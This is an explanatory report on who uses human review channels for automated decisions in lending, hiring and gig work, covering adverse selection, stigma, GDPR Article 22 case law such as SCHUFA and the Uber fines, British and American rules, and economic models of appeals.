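# Adverse selection and stigma in human fallback channels for automated decisions

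## What is a human fallback channel?

A human fallback channel is any route that sends a case to a person when a machine would otherwise decide it or has already decided it. Banks, welfare agencies and employers run such channels, some by choice and others because the law requires it (in the European Union, mainly through Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR). The channels are meant to let people catch some of the mistakes that automated systems make. How well this works depends a good deal on who uses the channel and what happens to them there.

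The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, gives the example of an online loan in *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* An applicant fills in a form, and the lender's website uses an algorithm and an automated credit search to give an immediate yes or no. Suppose the answer is no, and the notice offers a review by a member of staff. The applicant may ask for one because she knows that the unpaid debt on her credit file belongs to someone with the same name. Or she may suspect that the refusal is about right and ask anyway because she has nothing to lose. Most of the difficulties with fallback channels arise because the member of staff who opens her request cannot tell at first which kind of applicant she is.

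### Who sends the case to a person

In the loan example, the applicant sees the result and then chooses for herself whether to ask for a human. This route is called review on request. Under the regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the reviewer must look at the individual decision and have the authority to change it. ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026.) Spot checks by staff do not count, because the affected person does not start them. Another draft page, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. Nobody at the bank looks at the case unless the customer challenges the outcome, so customers alone determine which decisions a person reviews.

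With an opt-out, the same applicant might have asked for a loan officer before the algorithm ran, if the lender allowed it, and so without knowing the result. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of principles the White House published in 2022, treats opting out as a separate entitlement from human review after a failure, an error or an appeal. It also lists reasons why people avoid automated systems, and several have little to do with the strength of a person's case: the system may be inaccessible or inconvenient, or it may have replaced a familiar paper process.

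The applicant does not choose escalation. The system or the organisation's staff pass the case on, and she may never learn that they did. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied escalation in German consumer lending through a roundtable and interviews with 19 experts, ten of them employees of lenders. The banks' software gives its recommendation as a traffic light. Green means front-office staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the software has no clear answer, so the loan officer takes the case to a risk analyst, who can consider further criteria and decide largely independently of the software. Staff also bypass the system on their own initiative. One banker described a home loan for parents on parental leave, which an employee processed by hand because the case fell outside the norm. Another described a man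 who had taken a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment comfortably covered the gap, but the software registered only that he had no income.

These routes send different cases to human reviewers because each choice is based on different information. Someone who opts out is guessing how the software would treat a person like her. Someone who requests a review has already seen the decision, which was almost certainly a refusal, since people rarely appeal approvals. When the software refers a case to staff, it selects the cases it classifies as uncertain, which may not be the ones it gets wrong. It can report high confidence about a debt that belongs to another person. If an organisation combines all of these cases into one figure, such as "cases reviewed by staff", that figure is very hard to interpret.

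### Weak cases, strong cases and lemons

The fallback pool is the group of people whose cases end up in the channel. Each decision is about some quality of the person, such as how likely a loan applicant is to repay. Adverse selection means that the pool is weaker on that quality than the people who stay with the machine. Advantageous selection means that the pool is stronger on that quality or contains more people whom the machine has misjudged.

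The useful comparison is between refused applicants who ask for human review and those who let the decision stand. If a lender's algorithm is any good, the people it refuses are on average worse risks than the people it accepts, so refused applicants who seek review will look weak beside the lender's customers no matter which of them ask.

The economist George Akerlof gave adverse selection its best-known form in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which imagines a used-car market where sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers know only the average. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer. At a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2, which a buyer values at 3*p*/4, less than the price. So nobody buys at any price, although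 every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

The analogy fails in two ways when applied to the loan applicant, with the reviewer as the wary buyer and the request as the suspicious car.

Akerlof's car market unravels because each fall in price drives out the best of the remaining cars. A fallback usually has no price, so a lender that reviews refusals free of charge has nothing comparable that falls as the pool gets worse. Long delays, a tedious form, or reviewers who think badly of people who ask could have a similar effect. If strong applicants expect that kind of treatment and stay away, the pool could begin to unravel much as the car market does. Showing that this happens requires evidence that the bad treatment exists and that applicants know about or fear it, beyond the fact that people choose whether to ask.

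Users of a fallback channel also differ from used-car sellers in what they know. A seller has private knowledge of the car, while a refused applicant has private knowledge of herself and sometimes also of the machine's mistake. These two kinds of knowledge have opposite effects. The owner of a good car keeps it off the market because buyers will not pay what it is worth, but an applicant with somebody else's debt on her file has a strong reason to come forward, and the better her finances, the more obvious the mistake will be to her.

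Automated systems sometimes reject creditworthy applicants. Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines, lists the case of a customer whose credit card application Deutsche Kreditbank rejected by automated decision, despite a good credit history and a high income. The customer asked for the reasons and then complained to the Berlin data protection authority, which fined the bank 300,000 euros in 2023. According to the city's notice *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*, the authority fined the bank because it had refused to give comprehensible information about the rejection. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025) describes a similar case from 2025, in which a financial company's algorithms rejected creditworthy card applicants, again without adequate explanation.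 Neither case shows how common such applicants are among everyone an algorithm rejects.

### Three connected questions

To judge a fallback channel, one needs to know who uses it, how reviewers treat them, and what their cases show about the automated system.

The worry about treatment is stigma, which means treating a person worse because he or she used the fallback. It can come from a statistical inference ("people who ask are usually bad risks") or from dislike of people who make extra work. Akerlof quotes an early example of this suspicion from a 1957 insurance textbook, which said that companies selling accident and health cover were likely to "give a second look" to customers who came forward without an agent's approach. Stigma would be established if, of two applicants with identical files, the one who asked for a human did worse. A high refusal rate in the channel does not establish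 it by itself, since a weak pool would produce the same rate under even-handed reviewers. The White House had this risk in mind when it wrote that people who opt out should not be at a disadvantage for doing so.

Organisations and regulators use the figures from human review (the oversight signal) to judge automated systems. The ICO's draft asks organisations to monitor the outcomes of reviews because, if reviewers regularly change the decisions people challenge, something may be wrong with the system. This is sensible, but the reversal rate (the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes) covers only the decisions that somebody brought to a reviewer.

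The three answers depend on each other. Suppose applicants hear that a lender's reviewers regard people who request a review as difficult customers. An applicant with a strong case and another bank to go to will probably go there instead, so the people who still ask are more often those with no alternative. Reviewers then see weaker files and uphold more refusals, which confirms their low opinion of people who ask. The lender's figures improve even though the algorithm hasn't changed. Small things can also change who asks. The ICO warns that incomplete or unclear explanations may lead people to use their rights unnecessarily, so a badly written refusal notice could fill the channel with hopeless requests and make the algorithm look better than it is.

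Economists have begun to model this kind of feedback for job interviews. *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, from Chicago Booth, summarises work by Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who treat an applicant's choice between a human and an AI interviewer as a signal that the employer can use. In their model, the effects of offering the choice depend on whether the employer uses the signal and whether applicants know that it does. When employers use it, weaker applicants are worse off than under random assignment, even if applicants know this and choose accordingly.

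### Where the evidence comes from

Few organisations publish data on these channels. The White House blueprint called for regular public figures on who chooses the human alternative, how many requests for review arrive and how long people wait, but it is hard to find an organisation that reports all of this. Often organisations don't even publish the number of automated decisions, which is needed to calculate the request rate, the share of decisions for which someone asks for a human. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, estimates that such systems process the data of millions of people in Britain but finds no reliable count. The government's public register of algorithmic tools typically omits how many cases each tool handles. Public documents also describe only parts of the process in private lending, so Züger and colleagues had to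 reconstruct it from interviews.

Some organisations may not know that they should count requests for human review. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, and without realising it. An employer who believes that a person already decides every case has little reason to record who asks for human review.

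Most of what is known therefore comes from other kinds of evidence. The best is from field experiments, but there are very few. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment firm that was filling customer service jobs in the Philippines, and randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, reports that 67,056 applications were randomised. Of the applicants with a choice, 78% took the AI, and those who preferred a human scored higher on language and analytical tests. This is large-scale evidence of advantageous selection in a real labour market. However, applicants were choosing only their interviewer. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in every group, and told the applicants so, which leaves open who would choose a human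 when a machine makes the decision.

Court and regulator findings, such as those from Berlin and Hamburg, come from actual automated refusals and can be rich in detail. But many begin with a complaint, so they are selected in much the same way as cases in the fallback pool, and probably more strongly, since complaining to a regulator takes more persistence than asking a bank to look again. Audits avoid this problem because the auditor can examine a system without waiting for a complaint. The ICO's audits of AI recruitment tools found filters that let recruiters exclude candidates by protected characteristics such as sex or ethnicity. Such audits can reveal faults that no applicant could have noticed, but they don't show who asks for a human or why.

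There are also studies of similar choices, such as who buys insurance, who appeals an official's decision, and how job applicants react to different selection methods. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which adding a manager's review after an AI-based rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation. An applicant can think better of a company for that review and still not get the job. Findings from these studies apply to a real fallback channel only to the extent that the people studied had similar information and similar stakes to the people deciding whether to use the channel.

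## When does the law entitle someone to a human decision?

In the European Union, Article 22 of the GDPR gives the refused loan applicant her right to a human reviewer. It also restricts when the lender may let a machine decide alone. When the lender may do so, staff see only the cases of people who come forward. Otherwise, a member of staff should have taken part in every decision, and nobody should need to ask. Most of the recent court cases and fines are about when a machine may decide alone.

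### Article 22 step by step

The first paragraph of *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency in the case, sets out three conditions that must all hold: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effect on the person is serious enough. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's finances or reliability. The refused loan easily qualifies, because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example,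 along with online recruiting without any human intervention.

The second paragraph lists three exceptions. A machine may decide alone if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Even then, an organisation may base the decision on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

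Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where national law authorises the automation, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures", but the CJEU held in SCHUFA that these must include the same three rights. A person who receives a lawful automated decision of this kind can therefore always ask for a human, but Article 22 doesn't set a standard for how thorough the human review must be.

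### A ban, or a right to ask?

The "right not to be subject" to a decision in Article 22 can mean two things. It could forbid organisations to automate such decisions outside the exceptions, whether or not anyone objects. Or it could let each person choose whether to object.

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month, its algorithm refuses 3,000 of them, and no exception applies. If Article 22 is a right that people have to invoke, the algorithm can go on deciding, and staff review only the applications of those who object, perhaps 100. These people select themselves into the fallback pool, so reviewers can draw conclusions from their choice to object, and the lender learns nothing about the other 9,900 decisions. If Article 22 is a ban, staff have to take a real part in all 10,000 decisions, including the 7,000 that the algorithm would have approved. Nobody has to request a review,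 so reviewers can't hold a request against anyone.

The CJEU read Article 22 as a ban. It called the article "a prohibition in principle" and added that an individual does not need to invoke a breach of it.

There is still a pool of people who ask for a human, but only under the exceptions, and its makeup depends on which exception applies. If the lender can show that automation is necessary for the loan contract, the algorithm decides all 10,000 applications, and the pool consists of refused applicants who request a review. If the lender relies on consent, the pool includes two groups. Some applicants decline to consent, much like people who opt out, and need another route to a decision because consent under the GDPR has to be freely given. Others consent, are refused and then ask for a human. Under the national-law exception, the details depend on the statute.

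The scope of the contract exception therefore depends largely on the meaning of "necessary". If automation is necessary only when the lender could not offer the loan in any other way, few lenders qualify, and most will need staff on every case or consent from every applicant. If automation also counts as necessary when the volume of applications makes manual decisions impractical, many online lenders qualify, and human review on request becomes the normal route.

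Where people must request a human decision, they also have to know that they can. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a trade-press report, cites a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. A ban formally protects these people too, but somebody usually has to complain before a regulator investigates.

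### When a score is already a decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from another company, which makes it less clear who made the decision. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the issue to the CJEU.

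The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The CJEU was also worried that applicants would be left unprotected if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the agency would owe them no explanation and the bank, which would, generally doesn't have the information to give one.

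The ruling gives no threshold for "strongly", and it may well not cover a lender that treats a score as one consideration among several. The German banks that Züger and colleagues studied, which use traffic-light software, are a harder case. If front-office staff follow a red light almost every time, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the software has made the decision, even though an employee signs the letter.

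SCHUFA also means that an applicant can now seek review from the credit agency as well as the bank. Agency staff can remove a debt that belongs to someone else, but they don't grant loans. Bank staff can take account of a severance payment or a period of parental leave, but they usually cannot see why the score is low. If applicants with data errors go to the agency, the bank's review figures won't include some of the clearest mistakes in the process.

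In February 2025 the CJEU clarified what people are entitled to know about automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer not creditworthy enough. The court held that the person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula does not meet this requirement, but telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the outcome may. A company that pleads trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

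An explanation like this can change who asks for review. An applicant who learns that she would have got the contract if not for one unpaid bill can check whether the bill is hers. If it is, she has less reason to ask, and if it isn't, she knows what evidence to bring. Good explanations should therefore increase the share of requests that come from people whose automated decisions were wrong. This is an inference from the incentives, since neither judgment dealt with who uses the right.

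National authorities and courts have been applying these rulings. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority found certain automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22, and that in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on people before visiting their homes.

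### When a human is only a symbol

Organisations can try to avoid Article 22 by putting a person in the process. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this in one of its Uber judgments of 4 April 2023. Several drivers wanted the data and reasoning behind Uber's deactivation of their accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), a summary of the case, Uber replied that its Risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud. The court concluded that Uber had not shown these investigations to be much more than "a purely symbolic act".

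Nobody at Uber had heard the drivers before deactivating them. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the Risk team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. It looked for signs that human involvement could have changed an outcome and found none. An employer or bank that wants to rely on its staff's review would therefore do well to record what they examined and when they disagreed with the software.

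The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not accept trade secrecy as a reason for Uber to withhold information needed to explain the decisions, according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a database entry by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not properly complied and ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties.

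The Dutch data protection authority has since tried to describe meaningful intervention in general terms. Under its draft guidance of March 2025, as PPC Land summarises it, human assessors should have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and should use that authority when warranted. Outsiders can't easily check this last point, because a team that almost never overrules the software may be rubber-stamping, which experiments suggest is a real danger, or the software may almost never be wrong.

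### The 825 million euro fine

The same authority fined Uber 824.99 million euros in August 2026. This is the largest case about Article 22 so far. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. Its findings concern events between 2018 and 2022.

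*Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, describes two kinds of deactivation that the Dutch data protection authority classed as automated. Uber's systems suspended drivers' accounts temporarily when they flagged possible fraud, and deactivated accounts temporarily or permanently when customer ratings were low. The authority found no human intervention in these decisions, and a driver without an account cannot earn money through Uber. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. Uber has stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

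Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. Sterling reports its main objections in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters article. The company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It denied ever automating permanent deactivations of any kind, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. It also said that few people were affected, since it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which the authority also objected to.

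Uber's remaining objection was that it already had a fallback channel, since its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. Article 22 is a ban, so it requires more than a complaints procedure, though Uber's defence could be strong if the article were only a right to ask for a human. The procedure is one of the safeguards required when an automated decision is lawful, and providing it does not legalise a banned decision. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

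This order matters in practice. A driver whom the software wrongly suspends on Friday may have his account back on Monday, before a reviewer has opened his complaint, but he has already lost a weekend's income. He may not bother to complain. The shorter the suspension, the less a review on request can do about it, and the fewer wrong suspensions will appear in the review figures.

The fine may be reduced or annulled. Uber has appealed, and in October 2026 the European Data Protection Board noted that there was no final court decision. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under legal challenge. Uber's fine is about 1.85% of its 2025 worldwide turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%.

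### Britain drops the general ban

Britain kept the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), after leaving the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 in its own version with Articles 22A to 22D. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations* (2026) brought the change into force on 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how much the decision relied on profiling. The definition fits the Amsterdam court's approach, in which nominal human involvement doesn't count.

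The larger change is that, for ordinary personal data, an organisation no longer has to fit into a list of exceptions. A British lender can automate all 10,000 decisions without asking for consent or showing that automation is necessary for the contract, provided that it has a lawful basis for using the data and puts the safeguards of Article 22C in place. It must give applicants information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A person sees an application only if the applicant asks for this or the lender chooses to arrange it.

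Article 22B keeps a ban on fully automated significant decisions based "entirely or partly" on sensitive data. A lender that adds a single item of health information to its model must therefore involve a person in every decision that uses the item, unless one of two exceptions applies. The lender can obtain explicit consent, or it can show both a substantial public interest and that the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Article 22B also bars fully automated significant decisions that rely on a new legal basis for using personal data, which the 2025 act created for purposes such as preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people.

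Under the ICO's draft guidance, organisations must explain how to challenge a decision when they communicate it, and must act on a request within a month. They can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several. The reviewer should consider any new evidence the person supplies as well as the data the system used. Loan applicants who can go to another bank may not wait a month for an answer.

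The ICO also notes that people may in practice make representations, ask for a human and contest the decision at once, although the law lists these separately. If one lender counts only letters that mention human review and another counts every complaint about a refusal, their request rates will not be comparable.

Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying kinds of case in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Such a regulation could move a whole class of decisions into or out of the safeguards, so the number of people entitled to a review could change sharply even if no algorithm had changed.

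### American designs

California's privacy agency has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology under the state's consumer privacy law. From January 2027, the rules apply to businesses that already use such technology. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about matters such as housing, employment, education and health care. A business must tell people about the technology in advance and let them opt out of it. It does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision.

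Businesses can therefore choose which kind of fallback pool they get. Two large landlords in California might screen the same tenants with the same software, but one offers the opt-out and the other offers an appeal. The first landlord's staff see people who wanted a human before they knew the result, including some whom the software would have accepted. The second landlord's staff see almost only people whom the software has rejected. The second pool will probably look weaker on paper, and its reviewers may think less of the people in it. Comparing the two landlords' figures would reveal little about the software.

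California's rules also make exceptions for hiring and educational admissions. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses a tool solely to assess whether candidates can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Some rejected candidates may therefore have no right under these rules to reach a human.

For current employees, California legislators have considered a rule closer to the European ban. Senate Bill 7, which the governor vetoed in October 2025, would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. Legislators returned to the subject in 2026 with Senate Bill 947. Such a rule requires a person to be involved in every dismissal, so workers don't have to single themselves out by asking for one.

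Under Colorado's artificial intelligence act, as passed in 2024, people who receive an adverse decision in areas such as lending, housing or employment can correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The pool for human review therefore contains only people the system turned down. The state was still working on detailed rules in 2026.

### The European text under revision

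The EU has considered moving closer to the British approach. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. According to PPC Land, the package would have turned Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have made explicit that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could have taken it.

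That last point addresses the uncertainty about the word "necessary". The lender with 10,000 applications could no longer lose the contract exception merely because its loan officers could do the work. It would still have to provide a human review to anyone who asked, so the change would mainly have moved cases from general human involvement to review on request. Scholars disagree about how much a right to a human improves decisions, so whether that would be a loss is debatable. In early 2026 a compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, dropped the change to Article 22. The Commission's version has not become law, and the SCHUFA reading still applies.

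The European Data Protection Board has chosen recruitment for its 2027 joint enforcement action, in which participating national authorities examine the same subject and pool their results. They could ask employers how many candidates an algorithm rejected, how many of those candidates asked for a human review, and how many rejections the reviewers reversed. The answers would fill a large gap in the evidence, though some employers will probably not have these numbers.

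## Why would people who choose a human differ from those who do not?

Asking for a human takes time and effort, so people mostly do it when they expect to gain something. What they expect to gain varies from person to person, and so does what it costs them to ask. A simple rule describes the choice. A person picks the human if

(p_H − p_A) × B > c

Here p_H is her estimate of her chance of success with a human, and p_A is her estimate of it with the machine. B is how much better off she would be with the loan, job or payment than with her next-best alternative. c is the total burden of delay, effort and any stigma she expects for having asked.

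Stigma should be counted alongside hassle as a deterrent to choosing a human, because hassle alone does not seem to explain why people give up things they could have. *Stigma and the Social Safety Net* (Lasky Fink et al., 2026) points out that people fail to take part in welfare programmes even when the benefits clearly outweigh the hassle and the effort of finding out about the programmes.

The two chances are the applicant's beliefs, which may be wrong. An applicant who mistakenly thinks an algorithm is biased against her will behave just like one who is right. Beliefs also change when the algorithm changes. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) models people who decide whether to apply in response to the classifier that will screen them, so a new classifier changes who applies as well as who is accepted. Changing the algorithm should likewise change who opts out of it.

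### A worked example

Suppose a loan is worth 100 to each of three applicants, who can opt out of the algorithm before it decides. The table shows what each would gain by choosing a loan officer, and what each does when asking for one costs 15 or 30.

| Applicant | p_A | p_H | Expected gain | Cost of 15 | Cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor risk hoping for leniency | 0.1 | 0.3 | 20 | Chooses the human | Stays |
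| Good risk whom the machine misreads | 0.1 | 0.7 | 60 | Chooses the human | Chooses the human |
| Good risk whom the machine reads correctly | 0.9 | 0.8 | −10 | Stays | Stays |

At the lower cost, the loan officer sees both an applicant who is a poor risk and a good one whom the automated system misjudged. At the higher cost, only the misjudged applicant asks for a human, which looks like an improvement.

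A second misread applicant has the same file and the same expected gain of 60. He works shifts, has trouble reading the language of the form and would have to take an unpaid day off to gather his documents, so asking for a human costs him 70. He stays with the machine, which will probably refuse him. If it does, he will look the same in the lender's records as someone the lender was right to refuse.

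The lender's success rate can be misleading because it can rise while loan officers correct fewer of the machine's mistakes. Suppose there are 3,000 applicants: 900 poor risks, 100 good risks whom the machine misreads and 2,000 good risks whom it reads correctly. If asking for a human costs everyone 15, all the poor risks and all the misread applicants ask. If their beliefs are accurate, 340 of these 1,000 people succeed, or 34%. The lender then makes asking harder, so that it costs 70 for 40 of the misread applicants and 30 for everyone else. Now only 60 people ask, all of them misread, and 42 succeed. The success rate rises from 34% to 70%, but the loan officers approve only 42 misread applicants instead of 70.

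With review on request, the machine has already refused the applicant, so p_A drops to about zero and each refused applicant in the example gains 10 more by asking.

### Four kinds of sorting

First, people who choose a human may differ in true quality from those who do not. Weak applicants have little to lose by asking for a person, who may be lenient, while strong applicants risk losing an approval they would otherwise get. If this is the main reason people ask, the result is adverse selection. But strong applicants may expect a person to notice merits that a machine misses, which would lead to advantageous selection, as in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment with interviewers.

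People also decide whether to choose a human based on what they know about a machine's error. An applicant who knows that the debt on her file belongs to someone else has a low p_A and a high p_H. This is advantageous selection, because it brings misjudged people into the pool of people who choose a human.

The pool of people who choose a human can show adverse and advantageous selection at once. In the example with 3,000 applicants, 90% of those who choose the human at a cost of 15 are poor risks, while everyone who stays with the machine is a good risk. But the pool also contains every applicant whom the machine misreads. A loan officer who says that most people who ask for a human are bad risks would be right, and so would a regulator who thinks that the machine's mistakes turn up in this channel.

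Resources affect who asks for a human mainly by making it easier to ask. Money, free time, education and a friend who understands credit files all help. But well-off people also tend to have better alternatives, and an applicant whom another bank would accept has little at stake in a review. Resources can therefore make people more or less likely to ask. This sorting is adverse or advantageous selection only if the people with the resources to ask are also weaker, stronger or more often misjudged applicants.

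Finally, people sort by their attitudes to machines and past experience of discrimination. This is partly because these affect people's beliefs about their chances of success, but people also seem to want a human for other reasons. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two hypothetical hiring systems. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and the researchers randomly varied whether each one offered an opt-out or an appeal to a human. An appeal made people about 16 percentage points more likely to pick a system, and an opt-out about 13 points.

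The value job seekers placed on the appeal and the opt-out changed by less than three percentage points between the lowest and the highest error rate. This suggests that they did not want an appeal only to correct mistakes, since they should then have valued it more when the system made more of them. The choices were hypothetical, though, and using the features cost nothing. As Wang and colleagues note, respondents may also have doubted that an appeal would work well at an employer whose system made so many mistakes.

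The choice rule can allow for this preference by adding v, the value of dealing with a person, to the expected gain. Suppose v is 30 for the good risk whom the machine assesses correctly. Her total gain is then −10 + 30 = 20, which exceeds the cost of 15, so she chooses the loan officer even though she expects slightly worse odds. Her choice makes the pool stronger, but it isn't evidence of a fault in the machine.

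People who have dealt with biased officials may be less likely to choose a human. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) cites research by Howell and colleagues which found that automating loan processing increased lending to Black-owned firms, most of all where lenders' animus had been strongest. A business owner who has dealt with such lenders has good reason to expect little from a loan officer. If the algorithm then wrongly rejects her application, she may not ask for a human review, and no reviewer will see the mistake.

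Attitudes produce adverse or advantageous selection only if they correlate with quality or with being misjudged. Wang and colleagues found little sign that the preference for human involvement varied with age, gender or earlier experience of being assessed by AI, so attitudes may not differ between obvious demographic groups.

### Appeals as a way of finding errors

The legal economist Steven Shavell (1995) argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that a legal system has reason to let disappointed litigants start appeals because they have information about mistakes. If litigants with a wrong decision appeal and the others don't, the higher court can correct errors while hearing only a fraction of the cases. Shavell compares this with leaving the higher court to choose which cases to reconsider and with spending the money on better trials, which would raise the cost of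 every case.

*Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996) restates the core of the model. The expected return from an appeal is larger after an error than after a correct decision, because appeal judges are more likely to reverse an error. If the cost of appealing lies between these two returns, litigants appeal if and only if the first court made a mistake.

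Suppose winning is worth $100,000, and appeal judges would reverse 80% of wrong decisions and 30% of correct ones. An appeal is then worth $80,000 to a litigant with a wrong decision and $30,000 to one with a correct decision. If appealing costs $50,000, only the litigant with the wrong decision will appeal. If it costs $10,000, both will, but the state can add a $40,000 fee to deter the one with the correct decision. If it costs $100,000, neither will, but with a $50,000 subsidy the one with the wrong decision would appeal.

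This is the choice rule with p_A set to zero, since a litigant who does not appeal has lost. Applied to automated decisions, it gives a reasonable argument for using a cheap, imperfect algorithm backed by human review. Suppose each wrong refusal does $500 of harm, a review costs $150, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors that reach them. Each review of a wrong refusal then prevents $400 of harm on average, so spending less on the algorithm's accuracy may make sense. But the argument works only if the people whom the algorithm misjudges ask for review.

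This separation also requires reviewers to ignore the fact that someone asked for a review. Schwartz, in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1995), objected that rational judges would draw conclusions from the fact that someone appealed, and the separation would collapse. Shavell replied that judges are expected to base their decisions on what happened at trial.

### Do people know when a decision is wrong?

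Shavell's article has a section on litigants who are unsure whether the court made an error. How much this uncertainty weakens his argument depends on how common it is. *School Choice with Appeals* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega, 2026) offers some of the best evidence on this, from a laboratory experiment with 1,022 participants. Participants ranked schools, an algorithm assigned places, and some groups could then appeal rejections.

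In one version, an appeal succeeded only if the algorithm had violated the school's priority order. Under an algorithm that sometimes violated it, participants filed 166 of the 233 appeals that were certain to get them a better school, but also 465 that had no chance of success, so about one appeal in four had merit. Under another algorithm, which never violated the priorities, no appeal could succeed, yet participants took up 1,083 of 1,845 opportunities to appeal.

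Participants seem to have reacted more to how bad their result was than to whether it was wrong. Across all the groups that could appeal, having a valid priority claim made a participant 7 percentage points more likely to pursue a given appeal. Ending up with no school, compared with getting the first choice, made a participant 44 points more likely to do so.

The hopeless appeals do little to undermine Shavell's argument. Appealing is free in the model that Cerrone and colleagues were testing, so participants had little reason not to file them, and a fee would probably have deterred many. The 67 good claims that nobody filed are harder to reconcile with his argument, because a fee could only have increased that number.

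A refused loan applicant has more at stake than a laboratory participant and may think harder about whether to appeal, but her decision is also more difficult. If the lender shows her the file, she can recognise a debt that isn't hers, but she can hardly tell that the model gives too much weight to her postcode. A fallback that depends on people knowing about errors will therefore catch wrong facts about a person more readily than faults in the model, even though a fault in the model may affect many more people.

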